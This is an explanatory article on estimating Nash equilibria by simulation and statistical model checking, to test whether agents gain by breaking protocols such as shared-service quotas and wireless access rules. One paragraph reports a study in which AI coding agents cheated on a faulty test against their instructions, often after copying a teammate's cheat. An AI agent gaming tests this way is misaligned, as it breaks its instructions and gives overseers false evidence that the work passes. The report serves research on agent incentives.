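# Estimating Nash equilibria by simulation to test whether AI agents gain by breaking a protocol

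## What does it mean for breaking a protocol to pay?

A protocol is a set of rules for agents that share a system. Devices on a wireless channel follow a protocol when each waits a random interval before it transmits, and AI agents that share a computing service follow one when each keeps to its quota. Designers usually begin by showing that a system works well if everyone complies. Whether everyone will comply is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Its standard criterion is the Nash equilibrium, under which a protocol is stable if no agent can do better by breaking it while all the others keep to it. Researchers can calculate this exactly for small models but not for most realistic systems, so they instead simulate the system many times and compare how well an agent does on average when it complies and when it breaks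 the rules.

Sensible rules can fail this criterion. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (Wellman, Kim and Duong, 2013) cites Čagalj and colleagues, who concluded that selfish wireless devices invariably break the random-waiting rule in equilibrium. The researchers proposed a second layer of protocol that such devices would have reason to follow.

### Stochastic games, policies and payoffs

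The usual model of agents that interact over time is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step the system is in some state, which describes everything that affects what can happen next. All the agents choose their actions at once, and their joint choice determines what each earns at that step and the probability of each possible next state.

Suppose several agents share a computing service that is either normal or congested. In the normal state, an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step if it complies with its quota and 0.8 if it overuses the service. The operator detects overuse with probability d and responds by throttling the service, which becomes congested from the next step. During congestion, every agent receives 0.2 per step whatever it does, and the congestion ends with probability 0.5 at each step. The service stays normal as long as every agent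 complies.

A policy, or strategy, is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), a policy can depend on the whole history of play and can choose actions at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The shared service's protocol, "comply whenever the service is normal", is a stationary policy.

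Real protocols often allow a range of behavior. Wellman and colleagues studied a routing protocol in which each machine on a network keeps reputation scores for its connections. Each machine has settings, such as the score at which it drops a connection. They counted a whole region of these settings as compliant and everything outside it as a breach. The analyst decides where to draw that line, and the choice can change whether agents are found to gain by breaking the protocol.

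An agent's payoff is the sum of what it earns over a whole run, with later earnings counting for less. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies earnings one step ahead by 0.9, earnings two steps ahead by 0.81, and so on. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the earnings at successive steps, then

payoff = r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + 0.9³ r₃ + …

An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a payoff of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount factor of 0.9 can represent impatience, or a 10 per cent chance that the run stops after each step. The second reading is close to Shapley's model. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts that play in that model ended with probability 1. Transitions are random, and policies may be too, so we compare expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability.

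### Deviation gain, regret and equilibrium

Suppose every agent follows the protocol and then one of them switches to another policy while the rest carry on as before. That switch is a deviation, and its deviation gain is

gain = expected payoff after the switch − expected payoff from complying.

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of simulation-based work on games, calls the gain from switching to a best response the agent's regret. Regret is never negative, because an agent can always keep complying. Every agent's regret is zero in a Nash equilibrium and at most epsilon in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

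The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 5, and the agent it exploits earns 0. Suppose the protocol requires both agents to cooperate in a single round. Switching to defection raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 5, so its regret is 2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore classes mutual cooperation as an epsilon-Nash equilibrium only for an epsilon of 2 or more. Epsilon is in units of payoff, so it has to be judged against the payoffs in the game. Here an epsilon of 2 is two thirds of the payoff from complying, so it would be odd to call the protocol stable.

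There are still good reasons to allow some tolerance. Finding a better policy takes effort, which Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives as one reason players follow a recommended strategy. An agent may never look for an elaborate scheme that would gain it only 0.01. Tolerance also helps because some stochastic games have no exact equilibrium in stationary policies, while an epsilon-Nash equilibrium exists for every epsilon above zero (He and Parker, 2026, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*).

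A Nash equilibrium only has to hold from the start of the game, whereas a subgame-perfect equilibrium has to hold from every point, including points that compliant agents never reach. The difference matters for protocols that rely on punishment. For example, a protocol may require the other agents to cut off an overuser, even though doing so also hurts them. If the threat works, nobody overuses, nobody has to carry out the punishment, and the protocol can be a Nash equilibrium. But if somebody overuses anyway, perhaps by mistake, each of the others may do better by skipping the punishment. In that case the protocol is not subgame-perfect, and an agent who foresees this has little reason to fear being punished for overuse. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the stricter standard for this kind of game, as do He and Parker.

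### Why the check involves only one decision-maker

The definition holds the other agents' policies fixed, so checking one agent's incentives does not require working out how all the agents reason about one another. In each state the others act with known probabilities, and their choices are one more source of chance for the deviator. Averaging over those choices gives, for every state and every action open to the deviator, an expected payoff for the step and a set of probabilities for the next state. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in an uncertain environment. As Garrido-Merchán sets out, the optimal policy of this process is exactly a best response in the game.

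When the other agents' policies depend only on the current state, an analyst looking for a profitable deviation needs to compare only policies that always take the same action in a given state. According to *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), one of these policies is a best response among all history-dependent policies, so a deviator gains nothing more by randomising or by reacting to earlier events in the run.

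When a protocol has memory, the state must include what the player following it will do next. Under tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The opponent therefore faces a decision problem with two states, which Garrido-Merchán solves for a discount factor of 0.6. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for cooperating forever and 6.5 for defecting forever. Alternating does better because tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, which is too little at this discount factor. An analyst who tested only permanent defection would wrongly conclude that the protocol was safe. At a factor of 0.8, cooperating forever is best, at 15.0 against 13.9 for alternating and 9.0 for permanent defection.

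The same technique works for longer memories. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general rule that if all the other agents' strategies have the same memory length K, a best response needs a memory no longer than K. Finding a best response is harder when the deviator cannot observe what the others remember, because it must then infer part of the state. The equivalence no longer holds if the other agents keep learning and change their policies during play.

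### Solving the shared service

In the shared service, an agent has a choice only in the normal state, so there are two policies to compare: always comply and always overuse. If everyone complies, the service stays normal and each agent earns 0.6 at every step, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.0.

For the agent that always overuses, let N be its expected payoff from the normal state onward and C its expected payoff from the congested state onward. Each is the earnings of the present step plus 0.9 times the expected value of wherever the service goes next:

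N = 0.8 + 0.9 × [(1 − d) × N + d × C]

C = 0.2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × N + 0.5 × C]

The second equation simplifies to 0.55 C = 0.2 + 0.45 N. Substituting for C in the first gives

N = (8.8 + 3.6 d) / (1.1 + 1.8 d).

At d = 0.5, N is 10.6 / 2.0 = 5.3, so an agent that switches from complying to overusing loses 0.7. At d = 0.2, N is 9.52 / 1.46, or about 6.52, and the same switch gains about 0.52. Setting N equal to 6.0 gives 2.2 = 7.2 d, so the break-even point is d = 11/36, or about 0.306. At or above this point, compliance is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also subgame-perfect because the agents have no decisions to make during congestion. Below it, an agent that maximizes its payoff would overuse.

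The table lists these values next to what an agent would see if it compared only a single step. The last column gives the expected payoff of an agent that keeps complying while one other agent overuses. It comes from the same two equations, with 0.6 in place of 0.8.

| Detection probability d | One-step difference | Always overusing | Deviation gain | A compliant neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
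| 0 | +0.2 | 8.00 | +2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | 6.52 | +0.52 | 5.01 |
| 0.306 | +0.2 | 6.00 | 0 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 5.30 | −0.70 | 4.20 |
| 1 | +0.2 | 4.28 | −1.72 | 3.52 |

A one-step comparison puts overuse ahead by 0.2 at every d, even when detection is certain. Above the break-even point that conclusion is wrong, because the step on which the agent overuses includes all of the benefit and none of the loss, which comes later as congestion. More data would not correct the error, even if it made the 0.6 and the 0.8 far more precise. Payoffs have to cover runs long enough to include the later losses.

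The break-even point can also be derived from an agent that overuses once and then always complies. It gains 0.2 immediately, but with probability d it starts the next step in congestion. An agent that otherwise complies can expect 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73, less from the congested state than from the normal state. Discounted by one step, the expected loss is about 0.65 d, which equals the 0.2 gain at d = 0.306. A single lapse and constant overuse therefore break even at the same value of d. At d = 0.2, a single lapse gains only 0.07, while constant overuse gains 0.52.

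The discount factor matters as much as the detection rate. For a general discount factor g, the break-even detection probability is (1 − 0.5 g) / (2 g). This approaches 0.25 for very patient agents and is 0.75 at g = 0.5. Below g = 0.4 it exceeds 1, so agents gain from overuse even if the operator catches every instance. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma under "grim trigger", the rule of cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting forever. In that game, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. A researcher who observes defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has therefore measured that threshold and learned little about the agents.

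### What zero regret leaves open

A protocol can pass this test and still be bad. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which earns the two agents 2 in total, while cooperation would earn them 6. An equilibrium can also be unfair, because it only requires that no player gains by deviating alone. Garrido-Merchán notes that when the same game repeats and the players are patient enough, there are subgame-perfect equilibria in which one player averages 4.3 a round and the other 1.01.

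The test also counts only the deviator's payoff. In the shared service at d = 0.5, overuse lowers the overuser's payoff by 0.7 and each compliant neighbour's by 1.8. Part of that harm comes from the penalty, because throttling affects everyone. Better detection therefore deters more overuse, but it also increases the harm to compliant agents from each violation that still occurs. Halpern calls a protocol immune if agents who keep to it are no worse off when a given number of others do not, and gives an example of a protocol that lacks this property even though no one gains by breaking it. A group of agents bargain, and each earns 2 if all of them stay. An agent who leaves earns 1, so no one has a reason to leave while the others stay, but if one agent irrationally leaves, those who remain earn nothing.

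A Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out gains by players who deviate together. In another of Halpern's games, every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each earns 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest earn nothing. In every other case, nobody earns anything. A player who switches to 1 alone earns nothing, so "everyone picks 0" is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players who switch together double their earnings.

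Whether breaking a protocol pays also depends on the payoff the analyst writes down, so the verdict can be wrong if the analyst misjudges what the agents want. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model two users of a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission, whose messages may fail if they transmit together. If each user wants its message to get through, taking turns is an equilibrium and both messages arrive. If each wants to be among the first to transmit, both transmit immediately in the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, and either message may be lost. The channel and the available actions are the same in both cases.

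Agents sometimes break rules when they have almost nothing to gain. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, where nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected". Vaid did not assign the agents numerical payoffs, so the experiment did not measure a deviation gain. But if the benefit to an agent is having its work accepted, they had almost nothing to gain by cheating. Vaid considers an explanation that has little to do with incentives, which is that the record showed the agents working code that passed the faulty test, and language models readily adopt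 solutions they see.

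## How does statistical model checking test for a Nash equilibrium?

Model checking tests whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. A classical model checker explores every state the model can reach, so a positive answer is a proof. This becomes impractical for systems with many components, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. For some models with real-valued clocks, no algorithm can find the answer in every case. Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts the runs in which the property holds. The result is not a proof, but the method limits the probability of a wrong verdict. In 2012 researchers in Aalborg and Rennes used it to test whether wireless devices gain by departing from a common protocol.

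### Runs, properties and verdicts

Statistical model checking needs a model that a computer can run and a property that each run either satisfies or violates. Researchers write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the node delivers a message within 50 time units". If k of n independent runs satisfy the property, k/n estimates the probability that a run satisfies it.

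*UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) surveys a tool of this kind and illustrates it with trains that share a single-track bridge. A controller stops approaching trains while the bridge is occupied and queues them. In one simulated run, the queue seemed to stay at three or more trains after the start. The researchers therefore used the tool to estimate the probability that the queue falls below three at some point between 20 and 300 time units, which came out between 0.102 and 0.123.

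UPPAAL-SMC can estimate a probability, test whether a probability exceeds a threshold, or compare two probabilities without estimating either. For an estimate, the user chooses a precision and a confidence level, and the tool calculates the number of runs. For a threshold test, the tool uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, checking the results as runs come in and stopping once there is enough evidence for one side. The user must set a margin around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable, because distinguishing 0.5000 from 0.5001 would take an enormous number of runs.

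Direct comparison suits tests of whether a node is at least as likely to succeed when it complies with the protocol as when it deviates. But in a Nash equilibrium this must hold for every available deviation, so the Nash test estimates all the success probabilities and evaluates them together.

A sequential test can be biased when several processors share the work if it counts results as they arrive. In their survey, Bulychev and colleagues describe a system that succeeds with probability 0.58, where a success takes 100 time units and a failure takes 1. The failures arrive first, so using more processors makes the test more likely to reject the true claim that the system succeeds at least half the time. Taking equal numbers of runs from every processor fixes this. The Nash test doesn't have this problem because it uses a fixed number of runs for each estimate.

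A simulation also needs a probability for every choice in the model. According to the *Statistical Model Checking* page in the manual for PRISM, another model checker, random runs are not well defined when a model leaves some choices open. PRISM makes those choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. The resulting estimate describes an agent that acts at random, which is rarely the agent the analyst wants to study. To test incentives, the analyst therefore has to fix a policy for every agent, run the model, then change one agent's policy and run it again.

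### Wireless nodes as players

*Computing Nash Equilibrium in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) represents each device, or node, as a weighted timed automaton, which is a diagram of locations, such as "waiting" and "transmitting", with transitions between them and clocks that can run at different speeds in different locations. One clock can measure elapsed time, and another can measure energy use by advancing only while the node transmits. When several automata run together, each draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay acts first. For example, if node A's delay is uniform between 0 and 1 and node B's is uniform between 0 and 2, A acts first with probability 0.75.

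Each node takes one setting from a finite list and keeps it for the whole run, so a policy is a single number. The protocol is the setting p that a master node announces for every node to use. Each node has a goal, such as delivering a message before a deadline, and its payoff, or utility, is the probability of reaching that goal. The nodes are all alike, so it is enough to study one. U(p′, p) is that node's utility when it uses p′ and all the others use p.

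The setting p is a Nash equilibrium if U(p, p) is at least as large as U(p′, p) for every p′ on the list. Bulychev and colleagues relax this condition to

U(p, p) ≥ δ × U(p′, p) for every p′,

and look for the setting that satisfies it with the largest delta (δ). If delta is 0.99, complying earns at least 99 per cent of what any listed deviation earns. When complying earns 0.89, a deviator can then earn at most 0.89 / 0.99 = 0.899, so its gain is at most 0.009. The researchers relax the condition because an exact equilibrium may not exist when nodes cannot randomise over settings. There is a statistical reason too, which is that no finite number of runs can show that a gain is exactly zero.

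The test can find only deviations on the list, which excludes policies that change a node's setting after a collision or as its deadline approaches. As in the tit-for-tat example, an analyst who tries only constant behaviour can miss a profitable policy. Later methods search a wider range of deviations.

### Finding a candidate

With 100 possible settings, there are 10,000 utilities to estimate, one for each pair of p′ and p. The first phase is meant to avoid estimating most of them. It estimates U(p, p) for every setting and then picks untested pairs at random. It eliminates p if the ratio U(p, p) / U(p′, p) falls below a threshold for any p′. The researchers set the threshold at 0.9, so a setting is eliminated once a deviation appears to raise utility by more than about 11 per cent. A setting that survives comparison with every alternative becomes a candidate, and the procedure selects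 the candidate whose lowest ratio is highest.

If at least one setting survives, this pruning cannot remove the setting with the best estimated ratio, because every survivor's worst ratio is at least 0.9 and every rejected setting has a ratio below 0.9. If none survives, the researchers lower the threshold and reuse the existing estimates. The loop in the published procedure ends while one setting is still waiting, so that setting never becomes a candidate, even if it is the best. Implementations should correct this.

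The winning setting probably ranked first partly by luck, because when many settings are about equally stable, the highest estimate is likely to be one that random error has raised. The second phase therefore runs new simulations of the winner against each alternative. Only 100 pairs remain, so the researchers could do 100,000 runs for each, compared with 10,000 in the first phase.

In a network of five nodes, pruning reduced the number of pairs from 10,000 to 3,742. The first phase then took about 37 million runs and the second 10 million, and both phases together finished in less than 16 minutes on a cluster of eight quad-core machines. This many runs are possible only when each run is fast. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 runs of a simulation took 8,917 seconds when one agent consulted a language model, and about 2 seconds without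 the language model.

### From fresh runs to a certified delta

Let u be the estimated utility of complying and uᵢ the estimated utility of switching to setting i, each from n fresh runs. The central theorem of Bulychev and colleagues allows the analyst to accept that p is a delta-relaxed equilibrium, with error probability at most alpha (α), if

Σᵢ ½ [1 − erf(√n (u − δuᵢ))] ≤ α.

Here erf is the error function, used to calculate areas under the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. The sum has one term for each setting, and each term increases with delta, so a simple numerical search finds the largest delta that the data support.

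The proof starts with a single alternative setting, i. U and Uᵢ are the true utilities that u and uᵢ estimate, and setting i breaks the condition if U − δUᵢ is negative. The analyst sees only the estimate u − δuᵢ, so the theorem has to bound the probability of an estimate this high when the true difference is negative.

Each run is a success or a failure, so for large n the estimate u approximately follows a normal curve with mean U and variance U(1 − U)/n. The same holds for uᵢ. Multiplying an estimate by delta multiplies its variance by delta squared, and the variances of independent estimates add up, so u − δuᵢ has variance

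[U(1 − U) + δ²Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ)] / n.

The analyst doesn't know U or Uᵢ, but a product of the form q(1 − q) is never more than ¼. If δ is at most 1, the variance is therefore at most 1/(2n). Putting this worst case into the formula for the normal curve gives ½ [1 − erf(√n (u − δuᵢ))] as the maximum probability of a false pass. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so adding the terms for all the settings gives the theorem.

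The published proof omits δ² from the variance. The omission is harmless for δ up to 1, where the bound of 1/(2n) still holds, and all the published equilibria are in that range. Above 1 the bound can fail, and the researchers also tried their formula on artificial examples with δ up to 2, the value at which complying earns twice as much as any alternative. If complying always succeeds and every deviation succeeds half the time, the true variance at δ = 2 is 1/n, twice the supposed maximum. In a single comparison, a nominal error probability of 5 per cent would then be about 12 per cent. Replacing √n with √(2n / (1 + δ²)) corrects the formula.

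*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows that common confidence intervals based on the normal approximation miss the true value more often than their stated error rate, especially with few runs or with probabilities near 0 or 1. It recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. This problem matters little for the theorem at 100,000 runs, because using the worst-case variance leaves a large safety margin for probabilities near 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any number of runs, would replace each term with exp(−n(u − δuᵢ)²) wherever u exceeds δuᵢ. In the five-node example below, this lowers the largest delta that the test can certify from about 0.992 to 0.990.

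The union bound makes the test less precise than it needs to be. If p is not a delta-relaxed equilibrium, at least one alternative breaks the condition, and the test can wrongly accept p only if that alternative passes its own comparison by chance. The probability of this is at most alpha if each term is at most alpha, however many other settings are on the list, so the test could control the same error without adding up the terms.

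### How close to 1 can delta get?

The theorem gives a lower bound on delta. Bulychev and colleagues point out that a low value can mean either that an agent gains by deviating or that there were too few runs. One can calculate how much of a shortfall comes from the number of runs alone.

Take 100 settings that all earn exactly 0.89, so that nobody gains anything by switching and the true delta is 1. Assume that the estimates are also exactly 0.89. With alpha at 0.05, each of the 100 equal terms can be at most 0.0005. The normal curve then requires √n (u − δuᵢ) to be at least 2.327. With 100,000 runs, √n is 316.2, so

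0.89 × (1 − δ) ≥ 2.327 / 316.2 = 0.00736,

which gives a delta of at most 0.992. Chance differences between the 100 estimates would typically lower it to about 0.991. For a network of five nodes whose equilibrium utility is 0.89, the researchers report 0.990. They could have obtained this figure even if no deviation gained anything.

Some of the shortfall comes from how the theorem treats uncertainty. At a utility of 0.89, the true variance is well below the worst case, and using the true variance would raise the ceiling from 0.992 to about 0.995. Keeping the worst-case variance but dropping the unnecessary sum would raise it to about 0.996, ignoring chance differences. More runs would also narrow the gap, but quadrupling their number would only halve it.

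### Stable and efficient settings in Aloha

Bulychev and colleagues first applied the test to a version of Aloha, a protocol for sharing a wireless channel. Nodes listen to their own signals while they transmit, and when two transmissions collide, both nodes stop and wait for a random time. In each time slot, a waiting node transmits with some probability, which is the setting a selfish node can change. The candidate values run from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A node's goal is to send one message within 50 time units using at most 3 units of energy, which allows at most 3 time units of transmission.

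A selfish node does better to transmit less often if the other nodes transmit at almost every opportunity, because collisions use up its energy. If the others hardly ever transmit, it does better to transmit more often, because collisions are unlikely and it has a deadline to meet. An equilibrium should therefore lie between these extremes. Earlier researchers had calculated equilibria for a version of Aloha in which all nodes act in synchronised slots. Here the nodes start at slightly different times, so the game does not divide into rounds, and the study's researchers knew of no formula for the utilities.

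The table gives their results for two to eight nodes. The "best common setting" is the setting that gives each node the highest utility if all nodes use it. The values in the column for tied settings come from applying the calculation above to each equilibrium utility.

| Nodes | Equilibrium setting | Utility | Reported delta | Delta if all 100 settings tied | Best common setting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
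| 2 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Most of the reported deltas are close to what 100 tied settings would produce. They can be higher, as they are for six to eight nodes, because settings that do clearly worse than the equilibrium add almost nothing to the sum. The column therefore doesn't rank the networks by stability, and it doesn't show that the protocol is more stable with six nodes than with eight. The three-node network is an exception because sampling accounts for less than half of its delta's shortfall from 1, so some alternative probably did score about 0.01 higher than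 the supposed equilibrium.

The utility of 0.98 for the best common setting with seven nodes looks like a misprint, because adding nodes to a crowded channel should make success harder and the neighbouring values are 0.87 and 0.76. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2011) printed the same figure a year earlier. Both papers give a computation time of "7m62s" for four nodes, so the tables evidently contain at least one other error. The earlier paper lists the same equilibrium settings for two to seven nodes but no delta, so readers could not tell how strongly the simulations supported them.

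The price of stability is much clearer than the differences in delta. With up to five nodes, each node loses at most 0.01 in utility at the equilibrium. With eight, each node would succeed 76 per cent of the time if all of them transmitted with probability 0.14, but at the equilibrium they transmit with probability 0.41 and succeed only half the time. A designer who wants a protocol that selfish nodes will follow has to accept that loss or change the rules, for example by adding a penalty.

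### When the selfish choice is not to wait

The second protocol was IEEE 802.15.4, a standard for cheap, low-power devices such as household sensors. Under this standard, a node cannot detect a collision while transmitting, and a missing acknowledgement is the only sign of one. Before each attempt, the node checks whether the channel is clear and waits for a random time if it is busy. The researchers let a node multiply this waiting time by any whole number from 0 to 50, where 0 means no wait. The goal again combined a deadline with an energy limit.

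The only equilibrium they found was 0. A selfish node that retransmits immediately after a collision gets onto the channel first, and the honest nodes detect its signal when they check and hold back, which protects the selfish node. Čagalj and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about Wi-Fi, which uses a similar rule.

Bulychev and colleagues then divided the nodes into two coalitions of equal size, each representing a user who chose one setting for several devices. Waiting became stable without any punishment, because a user who transmitted at once now caused collisions among their own devices. For coalitions of two to five nodes, the equilibrium settings were 8, 15, 25 and 28, with deltas from 0.985 to 0.990. Nodes still waited less at equilibrium than at the best common settings, which ranged from 23 to 48. In coalitions of two, nodes had a utility of 0.76 at equilibrium and 0.85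 at the best common setting.

The result for "coalitions" of one node is harder to accept. The reported equilibrium setting is 11, although single nodes in the five-node network did best by not waiting at all. Its delta of 0.900 equals the pruning threshold, so it may not be a fresh estimate. Even if the delta is correct, it is weak evidence of stability, because complying earns 0.86 and a delta of 0.9 allows a deviator to earn almost 0.96.

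### Sensors in a power grid

*Statistical Verification of Medium-Access Parameterization for Power-Grid Edge Ad Hoc Sensor Networks* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies the same two-phase procedure to 20 sensors in an electrical substation, which also communicate under IEEE 802.15.4. Each sensor must send a status report every 45 seconds and raise an alarm within 3 seconds of a fault. It can use at most 150 millijoules per reporting cycle and must be available at least 90 per cent of the time during recovery from a blackout. A sensor's utility is the share of runs in which it meets its requirements. Its settings determine how long it waits, how long it listens before transmitting, how often it retries and how much of the time it is awake.

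Wang and colleagues use more careful statistics than the 2012 study. After screening with 10,000 runs per pair, they planned 100,000 for certification. They use Clopper–Pearson confidence limits and divide the permitted error probability of 0.01 by the number of settings (a Bonferroni correction). For each alternative, they divide the lower confidence limit for complying by the upper confidence limit for deviating. The smallest of these ratios is the "robustness coefficient", which serves as delta.

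Of the four settings that received a coefficient, Wang and colleagues label two "NE", for Nash equilibrium, and two "Opt", for the highest utility when all sensors use the same setting.

| Setting | Label | Range of backoff exponents | Utility | Reports delivered on time | Energy per cycle | Robustness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NE | 2 to 4 | 0.911 | 92.7% | 147.3 mJ | 0.970 |
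| B | NE | 2 to 5 | 0.914 | 93.2% | 149.2 mJ | 0.971 |
| C | Opt | 3 to 5 | 0.943 | 96.0% | 149.7 mJ | 0.973 |
| D | Opt | 4 to 6 | 0.949 | 97.2% | 148.6 mJ | 0.974 |

In Aloha, the stable settings performed worse than the best common ones. Here, the settings labelled "Opt" perform better and are also more stable. D has a higher utility than B, delivers more reports, uses less energy and has a higher robustness coefficient. The published procedure returns the setting with the best worst-case ratio, so on these figures it should have returned D.

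The order of the coefficients may have little to do with incentives. The reported coefficients follow the same order as the utilities. When a utility is closer to 1, its confidence limits are closer together, so the ratio of the lower limit to the upper limit is higher. Suppose there are 135 settings, as there would be with five possible values for the time awake, and the best deviation yields the same utility as complying. With 100,000 runs, the coefficient would be about 0.993 for A and 0.994 for D, even though the two are equally stable.

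The coefficients are also lower than that calculation predicts. If each estimate rests on 100,000 runs, a coefficient of 0.970 to 0.974 means that some deviation earned about 2 per cent more than complying, and none of the four settings is an exact equilibrium. But Wang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.003 for A and 0.002 for D, which are about what 10,000 runs would give. With 100,000 runs, they would be below 0.001. If the coefficients come from 10,000 runs, exact ties would produce about 0.977 for A and 0.983 for D, and sampling error would explain most of the shortfall from 1. Wang and colleagues give no payoffs for individual deviations, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is correct.

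On either reading, the evidence doesn't support the labels. All four settings meet the relaxed definition of equilibrium at 0.97, and nothing in the results shows that A and B meet the strict one. Wang and colleagues argue against D on the grounds that its longer waits and greater time awake make it more aggressive. But longer waits normally make a device less aggressive, and D stays within the energy budget by a wider margin than B. Setting B, which they present as their main result, has a backoff range that is not among the three they list as admissible. The reported improvement in utility, from 0.862 to 0.914, compares B with a baseline in which all the sensors retransmit hastily. It therefore measures how well B works when every sensor complies, not whether a sensor would gain by deviating from it.

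A sensor in this network may lose little by waiting, since it has 45 seconds to deliver a routine report. That would help explain why the settings with the longest waits do so well. The choice of which deviations to test may matter more. Bulychev and colleagues found that a selfish node under the same standard gains by not waiting at all, but Wang and colleagues tested only settings that comply with the standard and the grid operator's guidelines. The lowest backoff exponent on their list is 2, so they never simulated a sensor that skips the wait. Their coefficients bound what a sensor can gain by switching between permitted settings, and a device with altered software could still gain more.

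## How many simulation runs does a verdict need?

In the wireless tests, every run counted as a success or a failure. In most stochastic games, a run produces a return, the discounted sum of the agent's rewards. Returns in the shared service lie between 2 and 8, ten times the lowest and highest rewards per step. The number of runs per policy depends mostly on how widely returns can vary and on the smallest gain that matters. The number of deviations on the list has less effect on the runs per policy, but it has a large effect on the total number of runs.

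### Three possible verdicts

Suppose that every estimated payoff, for complying and for each deviation, is within η (eta) of the true payoff. A measured gain is one estimate minus another. At worst, the deviator's estimate is too high by η and the complier's is too low by η, or the reverse, so the measured gain is within 2η of the true gain. If G is the largest measured gain and epsilon (ε) is the tolerance, the verdict is:

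- "no tested deviation gains more than epsilon" if G ≤ ε − 2η;
- "a deviation pays", meaning that it gains more than epsilon, if G > ε + 2η;
- "undecided" in all other cases.

Budde and colleagues describe the same kind of test for a single threshold, with the answers yes, no and unknown.

With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 in the shared service, the protocol passes if the largest measured gain is at most 0.1 and fails if it is above 0.3. When the detection probability d is 0.2, the true gain from constant overuse is 0.52, so its measured gain will be at least 0.42 and the protocol will fail. At d = 0.28 the true gain is about 0.11, which is within the tolerance, but the measured gain could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.21. The protocol may therefore pass, or the test may be undecided, in which case more runs would help. If the true gain is exactly ε, no number of runs will produce a verdict.

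The tolerance, epsilon, must also be at least 4η, which is 0.2 here, for a protocol to be certain to pass when its best deviation gains nothing. The measured gain from that deviation can be as high as 2η, and the protocol passes only if the measured gain is at least 2η below epsilon.

### How many runs keep every estimate within eta?

Hoeffding's inequality answers this without any knowledge of how returns are distributed, as long as they lie within a known range. If the range has width c and the analyst averages n independent runs, the probability that the average is wrong by η or more is at most 2 exp(−2nη²/c²). For K policies, including compliance, the union bound multiplies this by K. Setting the result equal to alpha and solving for n gives

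n = c² ln(2K/α) / (2η²) runs per policy.

In the shared service c is 6, and with η and alpha both at 0.05 the formula becomes n = 7,200 × ln(40K). Comparing compliance with one deviation takes about 31,600 runs per policy. With 100 deviations, K is 101 and each policy needs about 59,800 runs. The count per policy less than doubles because K is inside a logarithm, but the total rises from about 63,000 to about 6 million because every policy needs its own runs. Halving η would quadruple both totals.

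Those totals are manageable with a fast simulator but impractical with a slow one. Blando and colleagues' simulation with a language model takes about 446 seconds per run. At that speed, even comparing two policies would take almost 11 months if the runs were done one after another.

The range from 2 to 8 assumes that play continues forever, but simulated runs have to end. Stopping after step 64 lowers each payoff by at most 0.9⁶⁴ × 8, or about 0.009, and it changes the gain by even less because compliance and deviation both lose something. Ending each run with probability 0.1 after every step and adding up the earnings without discounting would avoid this error and give the same expected payoff. But some runs would then be very long and returns would have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.

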